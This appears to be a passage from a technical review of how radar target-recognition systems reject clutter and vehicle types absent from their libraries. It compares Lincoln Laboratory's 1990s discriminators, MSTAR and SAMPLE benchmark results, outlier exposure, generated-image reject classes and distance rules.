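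The result refutes any general claim that a reject class fails on unseen classes, but it does not transfer easily to target recognition. Every target was a leaf photograph, so a network only had to learn what leaf photographs have in common, much like the rule about objects longer than 15 meters. The pretrained network already had features that distinguish leaves from cars. No test set contained an apple disease missing from the library, the counterpart of an unlisted vehicle. The comparison with outlier exposure is also uneven, because Shah retrained the reject-class network from the ImageNet weights but, for outlier exposure, only fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate.

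Much larger pretrained models still have this problem. Vision-language models compare an image with written class names, so a user can change the target library by typing a new list. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that these models often assign an object to a listed name when none of the names fits. Adding classes made the models worse both at their original task and at dealing with objects outside the list. Listing "tree", "barn" and "pickup truck" beside the target names amounts to writing out a reject class, which still misses whatever the user didn't think to list. Models have improved since 2024, but one that must choose from a finite list still needs some rule for rejecting every name on it.

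### From photographs to sensors

These benchmarks can isolate the effect of seen negatives because an experimenter can fix the targets and vary everything else, but they are a poor guide to how well a fielded system would perform.

One reason is that the ImageNet protocols take their training and test images from the same collection, so they test new classes under familiar conditions. Wang, Vaze and Han call this semantic shift. They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which the class is familiar but the conditions have changed, as when a car recognizer trained by day runs at night. A camouflaged target, or one seen by a different radar, is a case of covariate shift, and a recognizer should normally accept it. Training on negatives can make that harder. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on familiar classes under changed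 conditions by more than 10%, probably because it teaches uncertainty over a wide range of inputs, which can include altered targets.

Backgrounds also affect how well a classifier separates known objects from unseen ones. The *BackMix* study trained a classifier on ordinary photographs of 12 kinds of object, then moved the objects onto unrelated backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69%, and the AUROC for separating them from six unseen kinds of object fell from 67% to 59%. Training on objects with swapped backgrounds raised those figures to 87% and 84%, but lowered accuracy on the original photographs by about 4 points. A recognizer whose training vehicles all stood on one test range could have the same weakness, and a benchmark built from images of that range would not reveal it.

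Distance in WordNet also doesn't measure how different two objects look in a sensor image. Dogs and trucks look very different in a color photograph, but many different objects look alike in a coarse infrared or radar image. The candidates that reach an ATR classifier mostly resemble vehicles, so its problem is probably closer to the mixed protocol or the aircraft test, where negatives helped least, than to the all-dogs protocol.

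The ImageNet protocols are also too small to test an FPR of 0.045%, which is fewer than four of the 8,300 unseen images in the all-dogs protocol and about one in the hunting-dogs protocol. At 0.1% FPR, the lowest rate Bisgin and colleagues tabulate, the best of their 15 combinations of training and rule kept 36% of targets in the all-dogs protocol, 11% in the hunting-dogs protocol and 10% in the mixed protocol. A recognizer with three vehicle types has far fewer classes to confuse than one with 151, so its CCR could be much higher.

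## Radar tests against clutter

Radar engineers tested clutter rejection on real terrain long before the image benchmarks existed, and most did so without a reject class. Lincoln Laboratory's work from the 1990s is still the most useful evidence, because in one test the laboratory ran a finished recognizer, unchanged, on a district not used in its design. Many later experiments rely on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public US set of radar images of military vehicles and terrain. All of its clutter was collected at one site in one month.

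### Trees and buildings in a radar image

A SAR image shows how strongly each patch of ground reflects radar pulses back to the aircraft. Open fields look smooth and dim, and a frozen pond is almost black because its flat surface deflects the pulses away. Trees appear as scattered bright points with a shadow behind them. Buildings, cars and fences have flat faces and corners that reflect strongly. In the Concord image that Kreithen and colleagues used, the side of a church is a row of bright columns, one for each stretch of wall between the windows, and the clock on its steeple is a bright disk.

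The arrangement of the bright points helps to separate trees from vehicles. Lincoln's "fractal dimension" feature takes the 50 brightest pixels in a candidate and counts how many boxes it takes to cover them, first with boxes one pixel wide and then with boxes two pixels wide:

$$\text{dimension} = \frac{\log n_1 - \log n_2}{\log 2}.$$

Here $n_1$ is 50, since each of the 50 bright pixels needs its own small box, and $n_2$ is the number of larger boxes. In one example, a tree needed 41 larger boxes and a target only 20, because the target's bright pixels were bunched together. The dimension is therefore about 0.29 for the tree and 1.32 for the target.

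Polarization, the direction in which the radar wave vibrates, also helps separate targets from clutter. A wave that bounces off two surfaces meeting at a right angle returns with a different polarization pattern from one that bounces once or three times. Such corners are much more common on vehicles than in nature, so natural clutter returns mostly odd-bounce energy, while man-made objects return a more balanced mixture of odd- and even-bounce energy.

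A shed or a parked truck also has corners and tightly bunched bright points, so it resembles the targets on these features. When Kreithen and colleagues plotted candidates by three features, natural clutter lay apart from the targets, and the clutter that mixed with the targets was mostly man-made. Lincoln left those objects to the classifier. Natural clutter formed a roughly elliptical cloud, but man-made clutter had no regular shape, so a single reject output would have to cover an irregular region while leaving out the targets inside it.

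### Lincoln's one-class discriminator

The discriminator gave each candidate a score, $z$, equal to its squared Mahalanobis distance from the training targets divided by the number of features. It rejected any candidate whose score exceeded a cut-off. The average of $z$ over the training targets is 1.

Kreithen and colleagues trained it on vehicles at Stockbridge, New York, without camouflage or other alterations. They reasoned that nobody can predict how an enemy will alter its vehicles, so unaltered vehicles are a sensible choice for training, but any realistic test has to include altered ones. They tested on the same vehicles in different deployment conditions. The clutter came from mostly natural terrain at Stockbridge, a second Stockbridge area that included a farm-supply store, and the town of Concord.

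The team used no clutter to compute the average and covariance matrix behind this distance, but clutter influenced the choice of features. The team had 15 candidate features from Lincoln, a Michigan research institute and two defense contractors. For every combination, they calculated the expected detection and false-alarm rates from the statistics of the test targets and the clutter, then kept the best combinations. The calculated curves closely matched the measured ones, which is reassuring about the method. But the calculation needs the average and covariance of the clutter, so it can predict performance only for clutter that somebody has already collected.

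The best set for both Stockbridge areas had five features: the fractal dimension, the share of power in the brightest points, the object's diameter, its contrast with the background, and a polarization measure. In Concord, the best set had only three, because diameter and the share of power did not separate targets from clutter there. A discriminator tuned on farmland would have included two features that did not help in town.

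Extra features can make performance worse. When the team went from the best five features to twelve, performance fell sharply, which they blamed on differences between the training and test targets. Suppose camouflaged and unaltered targets look alike on five features, so both have an average $z$ of 1. A piece of clutter that differs from the targets by 3 standard deviations on two of those features has an average $z$ of 4.6. If a sixth feature is added that camouflage shifts by 4 standard deviations, and on which the clutter looks like an unaltered target, the camouflaged target's average rises to 3.7 and the clutter's falls to 4.0. A cut-off can then barely separate them.

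At equal detection rates, data that combined all polarizations gave a tenth to a hundredth as many false alarms as data from a radar that sent and received only horizontally polarized waves. Improving the resolution from 1 meter to 1 foot cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten. With horizontal polarization at 1-meter resolution, the discriminator added little or nothing to the prescreener.

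Kreithen and colleagues did not compare their discriminator with one trained on clutter as well as targets, so their study doesn't show what the one-class design gained or lost. Moya (1993), at Sandia, argued for the same design in *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, reasoning that many neural networks have open decision boundaries and so cannot separate the targets from everything else. The best network in Moya's radar experiments made no errors, even on objects from outside the trained classes. But its performance depended heavily on the number of training passes and on its "vigilance", the setting that controls how close a match must be, so a perfect score on one set of images is weak evidence of how it would do on another.

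### A test on new ground

Two years later, Lincoln ran its strongest test of generalization. In *Effects of Polarization and Resolution*, Novak, Halversen and colleagues (1995) ran all three stages on 56 square kilometers of Stockbridge clutter and 136 images of tanks and howitzers under camouflage nets. They set the cut-offs so that the prescreener and discriminator kept every target and the classifier kept 90%. They chose the discriminator's features by trying every combination of three or more features on the test targets and the Stockbridge clutter.

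They then kept the features, stored images and cut-offs fixed and processed another 18 square kilometers near Ayer, Massachusetts. The area is almost entirely buildings, vehicles, railways and roads. The table gives the number of false alarms left after each stage.

| After stage | Stockbridge, natural | Stockbridge, man-made | Stockbridge, total | Ayer, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreener | 1,697 | 1,760 | 3,457 | 4,133 |
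| Discriminator | 265 | 444 | 709 | 1,019 |
| Classifier | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The prescreener raised about 230 false alarms per square kilometer at Ayer and 62 at Stockbridge. The whole chain reduced these rates to 0.17 and 0.11, accepting 0.07% of the non-targets at Ayer and 0.17% at Stockbridge. In the earlier example with 10 targets among 20,000 candidates, about 38% of declarations would be correct at the Ayer rate and 21% at the Stockbridge rate, at 90% CCR. Although the recognizer had learned nothing about Ayer, the chain's acceptance rate there came near the 0.045% that would make half of the declarations correct.

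With only three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate at Ayer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.5 per square kilometer. Ayer held no test targets, so the test there measured false alarms on new ground but not missed targets. The team set the detection rate to 90% using the test vehicles themselves. The radar was the same at both sites, and the library held only two vehicle types.

The classifier's design probably explains much of the success. It ignored everything outside a rectangle slightly larger than the vehicle, and it subtracted the average brightness of the surrounding clutter before comparing a candidate with its stored views. Like the 1993 version, it rejected any candidate that matched none of them closely enough, which is a nearest-neighbor distance rule applied to pixels. The rule rejects houses in both Ayer and Stockbridge because a house doesn't look like a tank from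 any angle.

The Stockbridge counts also show that the stages did not divide the work neatly by type of clutter. The discriminator removed 84% of the natural clutter but also 75% of the man-made clutter, since its size features could reject objects much larger or smaller than a vehicle. The classifier removed about 99% of each kind that reached it.

These results depended on good radar data. With horizontal polarization alone, the discriminator removed only 15% of the man-made clutter at Stockbridge, and the whole chain produced 229 false alarms instead of 6. It labeled 210 of the 229 as tanks. The ground, the vehicles and the type of rule were the same, so a false-alarm rate from one radar is a poor guide to the rate on another.

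### Discriminators trained on clutter

In *Target Discrimination in Synthetic Aperture Radar Using Artificial Neural Networks* (1998), Principe, Kim and Fisher trained a discriminator on both targets and clutter. It measured the brightness at a point and in a ring around it, then took a weighted sum of these two numbers, their squares, their product and other terms. They trained the weights to bring the output close to 1 for targets and 0 for clutter, which makes clutter a reject class in a two-class system.

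The clutter came from one Lincoln flight over about 7 square kilometers near Stockbridge. The prescreener raised 4,455 false alarms there. The team used 550 of them, picked at random, for training and the other 3,905 for testing. The discriminator let through 385 of the test false alarms when the team set it to keep every target, and 118 when they let it lose 1% of the targets.

They also trained small neural networks on the same features, and the results depended heavily on the loss, more than on the size of the network. With the usual squared-error loss, the networks matched the desired outputs more closely on average, but the worst of them let through 1,892 pieces of clutter because a few targets had received very low outputs and the cut-off had to be low enough to keep them. A loss that penalized the largest errors on targets more heavily cut the number to 292.

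These figures are for seen negatives, because the team drew the training and test clutter at random from the same strip of land, and both sets may contain pieces of the same tree line or farmyard. The team also took vehicle images from a separate collection and inserted them, without shadows, into open fields to serve as targets. According to Principe and colleagues, Lincoln later confirmed with real targets that the method improved on the prescreener, but that isn't a test on new terrain. The trained discriminator let through 10% of its clutter and Lincoln's let through 21%, but the targets, features and clutter all differed, so we can't tell from these results whether training on clutter beats a one-class rule.

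Working systems have since begun using machine learning to reject clutter. Slides from Sandia describe a machine-learning stage in the laboratory's newer radar recognizer that removes clutter to lower the false-alarm rate.

Little published radar work trains a rejector on clutter from one site, terrain or season and tests it on another. The Ayer test comes closest, but it used the Stockbridge clutter only to choose features. Recent work on new terrain mostly tests whether a network can still identify targets when the background changes. For example, *IRASNet* (2024) tested networks on backgrounds of grass, trees and shadow that were absent from training. Three competing methods identified 85% to 88% of the targets correctly, and the paper's own network, which suppresses clutter in its features, identified 93%. This kind of test measures how often a network fails to identify targets on unfamiliar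 ground, but it includes no clutter for the network to reject.

### Rejecting MSTAR clutter

David Casasent's group at Carnegie Mellon University ran a series of rejection tests on MSTAR. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, described their work as the first to reject MSTAR's confusers and clutter images while classifying its ten vehicle types, including variants of some. They used the magnitudes of each image's Fourier transform as features. Moving an object within the image changes only the phases of the transform, so these features don't depend on exactly where the object sits.

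The feature space trajectory classifier represents each vehicle as a chain of line segments joining its features at successive viewing angles. It assigns an image to the nearest chain. An image far from every chain matches no vehicle, so the classifier can reject it by distance and needs no clutter class. Like a nearest-neighbor rule, the classifier doesn't average a vehicle's views.

Ramamoorthy and Casasent tested clutter rejection with all ten vehicles as targets. In a separate test, they classified eight vehicles and used the other two as confusers. That test belongs with the experiments on vehicle types left out of training.

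Later work by the group used non-target images to tune a design that has no reject class. In *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2005) built several filters for each vehicle, each of which responds strongly to images of that vehicle over a range of angles. They built the filters from vehicle images but used confuser and clutter images to help set each filter's main parameter. Two years later, in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, they extended the method to ten vehicles and kept confusers, clutter and test images out of both the training and the validation data. The later protocol is the better test of unseen non-targets because clutter images had already helped to shape the filters in the earlier one.

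### What MSTAR clutter can show

Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross (2004), in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, describe the public clutter data as 100 large scenes that the Air Force program collected near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995. The vehicle images come partly from that collection and partly from a second one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. Both collections used Sandia's radar.

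Wise and colleagues ran a prescreener over the 100 scenes and got 1,160 target-like patches, which they sorted into six types (the published counts add up to 1,159). They then grouped the types into sets A to D for tests of increasing difficulty.

| Type of clutter | Examples | Patches | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, uniform area | Grass field, forest canopy | 120 | A |
| Natural, edge or corner | Tree line, stream | 73 | B |
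| Man-made, edge or corner | Fence, road | 189 | B |
| Man-made, uniform area | Large building, parking lot | 122 | B |
| Natural, isolated object | Tree, rock | 310 | C |
| Man-made, isolated object | Small building, vehicle | 345 | D |

This sorting makes it possible to measure how far a reject class generalizes across kinds of clutter. AdaptSAPS, a set of programs for testing recognizers that learn during use, deliberately starts the recognizer with only 72 images of one T-72 tank and 72 patches from set A. The recognizer is then tested on harder clutter in a series of simulated missions. A reject class initially trained only on grass and forest canopy must handle fences, then trees, then small buildings. A developer could also leave out the adaptation, train on some sets and test on the others.

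The standard missions are too small to measure low false positive rates (FPRs). The "hard clutter" mission has 120 images, half of them clutter, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 1.7%. Even if a recognizer rejected all 1,160 patches in the full collection, its true FPR could still be as high as about 0.26%. A developer would need about 6,700 patches without an error to rule out rates above 0.045%.

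The larger limitation is that tests on MSTAR clutter can't measure whether rejection carries over to another region, season or radar. Patches from Huntsville in September share their vegetation, soil moisture and building styles, no matter how a developer splits them. In a comparison of the three rules, a reject class trained on this clutter would also benefit from training on the same site, while a distance rule trained on targets alone would not.

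Neural networks can also exploit the background around a target. MSTAR's vehicles sit at the center of their images on similar grassy ground, and each type has much the same surroundings in training and test images. In the usual test, networks train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and are tested at 15, and they have scored close to 99% for years. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects evidence that some of this accuracy comes from the ground. In one experiment, blanking out the clutter around the vehicles cut a network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and masking the vehicles but leaving the clutter cut it to 27%. In another, replacing the clutter in the test images with clutter from elsewhere cut accuracy to 50–60%. Schumacher and Rosenbach, and later Schumacher and Schiller, had already warned against extrapolating from MSTAR because several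 methods did well by exploiting identical clutter in training and test images.

A reject class could take the same shortcut. Since the clutter patches all come from Huntsville, Alabama, and many of the vehicles from Eglin, Florida, a network could reject some patches by recognizing Alabama ground, without learning what a vehicle looks like. It would score well on MSTAR but might reject a real tank on unfamiliar ground or accept a barn on Florida grass. Wise and colleagues told users not to exploit the sites, times and coordinates in the image files, but the pixels can contain some of the same information.

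Developers can try to remove the background cue during training. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) replaces the real clutter around each vehicle with random noise or a blank background and trains the network to give the original and altered images similar features. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), randomly rescaling the clutter's brightness reduced the networks' reliance on the background, but large networks still overfitted to it because rescaling leaves the texture of the ground intact. Lincoln's 1995 classifier largely avoided the problem by using only the part of the image inside a vehicle-sized rectangle.

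## Radar tests against vehicle types left out of training

Another armored vehicle is harder to tell from a tank than a tree or a shed is. To test this case, experimenters train a recognizer on some of MSTAR's ten vehicle types and use the rest as unseen non-targets. In these tests, training on non-target examples unlike military vehicles has done little to help recognizers reject the left-out types. Examples made to resemble the targets appear to help more. With every kind of decision rule, the result depends heavily on which vehicles the experimenter leaves out.

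### The hold-out design

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten types as four personnel carriers (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), two tanks (T-62 and T-72), the 2S1 self-propelled gun, the ZSU-23-4 air-defense vehicle, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

Three of the ten types can be left out in 120 ways, and the resulting tests are not equally hard. The BTR-60 and BTR-70 are successive models of eight-wheeled carrier, so a recognizer trained on one must reject the other based on small differences. The bulldozer has no similar vehicle in the set. A result from a single split may therefore depend more on which types were left out than on the method.

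The same radar imaged all ten MSTAR vehicle types, so a network can't reject a held-out type because of a difference in sensor, but it might do so because of the ground. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a network given only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around each vehicle identified the type correctly 73% of the time, against 10% by chance. If a recognizer rejects a held-out type because the ground around it is unfamiliar, a hold-out test would overstate its ability to reject new vehicles.

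Some experiments use SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), a data set that pairs measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE and defined new experiments, because recognizers must handle confusers from outside the library as well as classify accurately.

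### Negatives that are mostly ships

The most informative test of training negatives comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) considered a developer with only a few labeled images of each target type but many unrelated radar images. The roughly 100,000 unrelated images came from eight public sources. About 90% of them showed ship-like targets, one source contributed civilian vehicles, and none contained an MSTAR vehicle.

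Inkawhich used this collection twice, first to teach a network general radar features with SimCLR, which needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or adding noise. It trains the network to give those copies similar features and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones.

Inkawhich then froze that network and trained a small classifier on its features, with between 1 and 25 labeled images of each MSTAR type. One version used only these images for training. The other also used the 100,000 unrelated images as negatives, through outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the target types when the input is a negative. Neither version had a reject class.

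The recognizer accepted or rejected an image by its highest softmax probability, after dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ of 100. With such a large temperature the probabilities are nearly equal, and to a close approximation

$$\max_c \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{l_{\max}-\bar l}{T}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of types, $l_{\max}$ is the top logit and $\bar l$ is the average logit. The score therefore ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average. It also avoids the rounding to exactly 1 that spoiled some softmax thresholds on ImageNet.

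Each run used seven of the ten vehicle types, chosen at random, as the library and the other three as unseen non-targets. Inkawhich also tested images that were progressively less like the targets: simulated radar images of vehicles on various backgrounds, handwritten digits, and random noise. None of these test images was among the training negatives. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 250 runs.

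| Unfamiliar images | 5 per type, targets only | 5 per type, outlier exposure | 25 per type, targets only | 25 per type, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 64% | 67% | 82% | 84% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 40% | 87% | 53% | 87% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 56% | 96% | 68% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits | 16% | 96% | 22% | 96% |
| Random noise | 27% | 99.5% | 21% | 99.5% |

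Without negatives, the classifier did worst on the images least like a vehicle. An AUROC of 21% means that a noise image scored higher than a real known vehicle about four times in five. Inkawhich calls this surprising and doesn't explain it, but it fits the proof by Hein and colleagues that ordinary networks can be very confident far from their training data. Outlier exposure fixed the problem almost completely, although the negatives contained neither digits nor noise, so the benefit generalized to kinds of negatives not seen in training.

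Adding negatives to training helped very little with the held-out vehicles. With 25 images per type, the share of pairs in which an unknown vehicle outscored a known one fell from 18% to 16%. For simulated vehicles on roads, the same negatives cut that share from 32% to 3%. Adding target images helped far more with the held-out vehicles. Going from 5 to 25 images per type raised the AUROC by 18 points without any negatives, while adding 100,000 negatives raised it by 2 to 6 points, depending on the number of target images.

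An AUROC of 84% is also far from what a recognizer needs. Inkawhich gives no CCR at a low FPR. As a rough conversion, if the scores of known and held-out vehicles followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 84% would mean keeping about 18% of targets at 1% FPR, up from about 15% without the negatives.

The results on simulated vehicles also need some caution because the simulated sets differ in their backgrounds. With outlier exposure, AUROC was 10 points lower on grass, the ground in MSTAR's vehicle images, than on roads. The network therefore seems to reject unlisted vehicles partly because of the ground, so it may well reject a library tank on a road too.

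These classifiers had no reject output, so the experiment tests the use of training negatives rather than a reject class. Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis implies that an ideal reject class trained on the same ships would learn the same estimate of whether an object is a target, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better on a held-out personnel carrier.

### Bringing the negatives closer to the targets

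Ship images are weak negatives because ships differ greatly from tanks, while the other military vehicles are much more like tanks. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* for classifiers with closely related classes, such as species of birds. They argue that when the known classes are that similar, unknown ones are likely to be similar too, which makes them extremely hard to detect. They found that even a diverse set of training negatives didn't cover the region where such unknowns fall.

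Their remedy blends target images with negatives and trains the network's confidence to fall linearly as the negative's share grows. Suppose the library has seven types and a blend is 70% tank and 30% ship, where the ship is a negative. The tank's share counts toward tank and the ship's share spreads evenly over all seven types, so the network should give tank a probability of $0.7 + 0.3/7$, or about 0.74. For a blend that is 30% tank, the probability should be 0.40. The blends provide training examples between targets and negatives, which ordinary outlier exposure lacks. The researchers report that this works for closely related classes. But a blend of a tank and a ship isn't a personnel carrier, so radar tests are needed to show whether the method helps with unlisted vehicles in radar images.

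An earlier radar method searched for the most misleading version of each negative. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, call it adversarial outlier exposure. For a negative $\tilde x$, the training software looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the network as confident as possible, and the network then learns to be uncertain about the altered image:

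$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log S_c(\tilde x+\delta).$$

Here $S_c$ is the softmax probability of type $c$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The loss is largest when the network is most confident in one type, so the search finds the inputs near a negative where the network is most wrong. Hein and colleagues used the same idea with noise images.

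On SAMPLE, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the method nearly doubled detection of unfamiliar images "in key settings" compared with ordinary training, and that it worked especially well when all the training images of targets were simulated. They also varied how closely the unfamiliar images resembled the targets. Inkawhich's doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (2021), which includes this work, reports that detection improved at various levels of similarity and that the systems reliably rejected unlisted types closely related to known ones.

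The later experiment with ships supports a less hopeful verdict. The two studies used different data, negatives and numbers of target images, and the later one used plain outlier exposure on a frozen network, so comparing them can't show how much the adversarial step contributes. "Nearly doubled" is also a ratio, so it doesn't give the share of unlisted vehicles still classified as targets.

#### A reject class trained on generated images

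The strongest result for a reject class on held-out radar vehicles comes from training without real negatives. In *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, Li, Ren and colleagues train two networks against each other. A generator is trained to produce artificial radar images that pass for real images of a known type. A classifier with seven target outputs and one reject output is trained to identify the real vehicles and put the generated images in the reject class. As the generator improves, its images move closer to those of the real vehicles, and the classifier has to draw a tighter boundary around the real vehicles.

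Generators often settle on a few images that work and repeat them, so Li and colleagues produce the images in pairs with the same label and reward the generator for making the two different. They also add a loss that pulls the features of real vehicles toward a common center and pushes those of generated images farther from it by a set margin. This makes the classifier somewhat like a distance rule, even though it rejects an object whenever the reject output is the largest.

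The library contained the 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, D7, T-62, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23-4. The unseen types were the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and the library held close relatives of the last two. Li and colleagues trained on images from one depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down) and tested on images from an angle 2 degrees different. They ran a similar test on the measured images in SAMPLE. The table gives the share of all test images, known and unknown, that each method handled correctly. The last row, calculated from the numbers of test images, gives the share for a recognizer that names every known vehicle correctly and never rejects anything.

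| Method | MSTAR | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reject class with generated images | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Multitask learning | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| A separate two-way classifier for each type | 86.3% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial reciprocal points | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| OpenMax | 69.6% | 80.8% |
| Perfect naming, no rejection | 75.8% | 69.4% |

OpenMax, which turns an image's distance from the known types into a reject probability, did worse on MSTAR than a recognizer that never rejected anything could have. Its recall was about 70%, which suggests that it rejected many known vehicles. The reject class scored about 5 points higher than the next-best method on each data set. Li and colleagues also cut the number of known types from seven to three and report that their method performed steadily while the others fluctuated.

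This is good evidence that a reject class can generalize to vehicles it has never seen, provided its negatives lie close to the targets. However, we can't tell from the figures how many images of unlisted vehicles the method accepted. If 91.7% is its accuracy on all 2,425 MSTAR test images, it got about 200 wrong. Of the test images, 587 showed unlisted vehicles, and the method could have accepted anywhere from none of these, if every error was on a known vehicle, to about a third, if every error was an accepted unknown.

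Li and colleagues present the lack of a threshold as an advantage, since other methods need one chosen from experience. For target recognition it is also a limitation, because training fixes the balance between lost targets and false alarms. A designer who needs an FPR of 0.045% would have to add a threshold to the reject output. The test also covers only one choice of unseen vehicles, and other experiments show how much that choice can affect the results.

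### Rules that need no negatives

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested distance rules on five choices of library. They trained a small convolutional network on a quarter of the MSTAR training images and measured how well each rule separated known vehicles from held-out ones. In one test the network knew the 2S1 and the four personnel carriers, and in another it knew only the other five types. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 91% in the first test and 45% in the second, where held-out vehicles looked slightly more typical of the library than the library vehicles did. OpenMax fell from 74% to 62%. A softmax threshold also worked well in one test and poorly in the other.

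The swap doesn't change the number of known or unknown types, so the openness measure of Scheirer and colleagues is the same in both tests. One possible explanation is that a library with four personnel carriers requires the network to learn fine differences between similar vehicles. A library of two tanks, a truck, a bulldozer and an air-defense vehicle can often be sorted by cruder features, which a personnel carrier may share with one of those vehicles. Lee and Kim didn't test this explanation.

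Their own method compares the new image with individual training images. It first rescales each image's list of features to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then subtracts the feature list of a training image from that of the new image and examines the differences, which Lee and Kim call residuals. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two lists, the variance of the residuals is

$$\sigma^2 = 2(1-\rho).$$

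Two images of the same vehicle type might have a correlation of 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.2. Unrelated images have a correlation near 0 and a variance near 2. The recognizer makes this comparison for every library type and rejects the object if it fits none. In its simplest form, the method is therefore a distance rule based on correlation, and Lee and Kim found that it performed much like direct correlation. They also used the residuals as inputs to other distance rules. The table gives the AUROC for the five tests.

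| Types left out of the library | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance on residuals | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 91% | 87% | 81% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 45% | 63% | 66% |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 46% | 87% | 87% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2 and BRDM-2 | 92% | 94% | 91% |

The Mahalanobis rule performed more consistently with residuals, and plain correlation was about as consistent. All three rules still performed much worse when the library held only the tanks, truck, bulldozer and air-defense vehicle. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the three in the second through fourth rows, but a developer who had tested only the first row would have picked it.

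#### Cut-offs from training images

AUROC does not test the choice of a cut-off, which gave the distance rules more trouble. Lee and Kim set each type's cut-off at the largest value that any of its training images produced, which uses no negatives. They then varied the number of training images, keeping the first row's division of types. With all 1,784 images, the Mahalanobis rule accepted 99% of known vehicles but rejected only 9% of unknown ones. With 448 images, it accepted 85% of known vehicles and rejected 80% of unknown ones. With 180 images, it accepted only 2% of known vehicles and rejected all unknown ones.

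The AUROC fell only from 93% to 85% over those three tests, so the rule still ranked the vehicles fairly well. Its cut-off, however, swung from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. Small samples explain at least part of this swing. A covariance matrix estimated from few images fits those images too closely, so they appear nearer to the average than new images of the same vehicle do, and a cut-off taken from them is too strict. With many images, the largest training distance may belong to one odd image, and a cut-off loose enough to accept it also accepts much else. A more flexible model, such as a mixture of several bell curves for each type, would have the same difficulty if its cut-off came from the images it was fitted to.

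Lee and Kim say that designers usually tune a threshold on a few test samples, and that the threshold becomes less accurate as the detector meets more kinds of unknown target. Bendale and Boult had warned of the same problem with photographs. The number of target images also affected rejection under every rule that Lee and Kim tried. The AUROC of the correlation rule fell from 92% with all the images to 53%, barely above chance, with 90 images spread over five types. Inkawhich likewise found that more images of the known vehicles were the best protection against unknown ones.

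### Known vehicles in new conditions

A recognizer has to reject a personnel carrier that isn't in its library, but accept a tank that is, even from an angle missing from its training images. Both are unfamiliar, so a score that measures familiarity may treat them alike.

Radar images change quickly with the depression angle. The length of a vehicle's shadow is its height divided by the tangent of that angle, so a vehicle 2 meters high casts a shadow of 7.5 meters at 15 degrees, 6.5 meters at 17 degrees and only 3.5 meters at 30 degrees. As the angle changes, the strongest reflections also come from different parts of the vehicle. The 2-degree gap between training and test images in MSTAR's standard test hardly changes the image, but a common "extended" test uses training images taken at 17 degrees and test images taken at 30.

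Inkawhich compared the scores of three groups of images under outlier exposure: known vehicles at 15 degrees, known vehicles at 30 degrees, and held-out vehicles at the standard angle. The scores separated known vehicles at 15 degrees from held-out vehicles fairly well, but the network gave low scores to both the held-out vehicles and the known vehicles at 30 degrees. A cut-off strict enough to reject most held-out vehicles would therefore also reject most known vehicles at 30 degrees. Inkawhich concludes that this design can't combine high accuracy at both angles with reliable rejection, and expects the conflict to be worse with fewer training images.

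With 25 images of each of four types, the classifier trained with outlier exposure still named 81% of the vehicles correctly at 30 degrees, so a strict cut-off would probably discard many vehicles that it had named correctly.

The thesis claims that the earlier systems combined high accuracy in extended conditions with reliable rejection of unlisted types, but it tested accuracy at steep angles and rejection in separate chapters, on different data sets. A network can name a vehicle correctly at a steep angle and still give it a score below the cut-off for acceptance, so good results in separate tests don't show that one cut-off would work for both.

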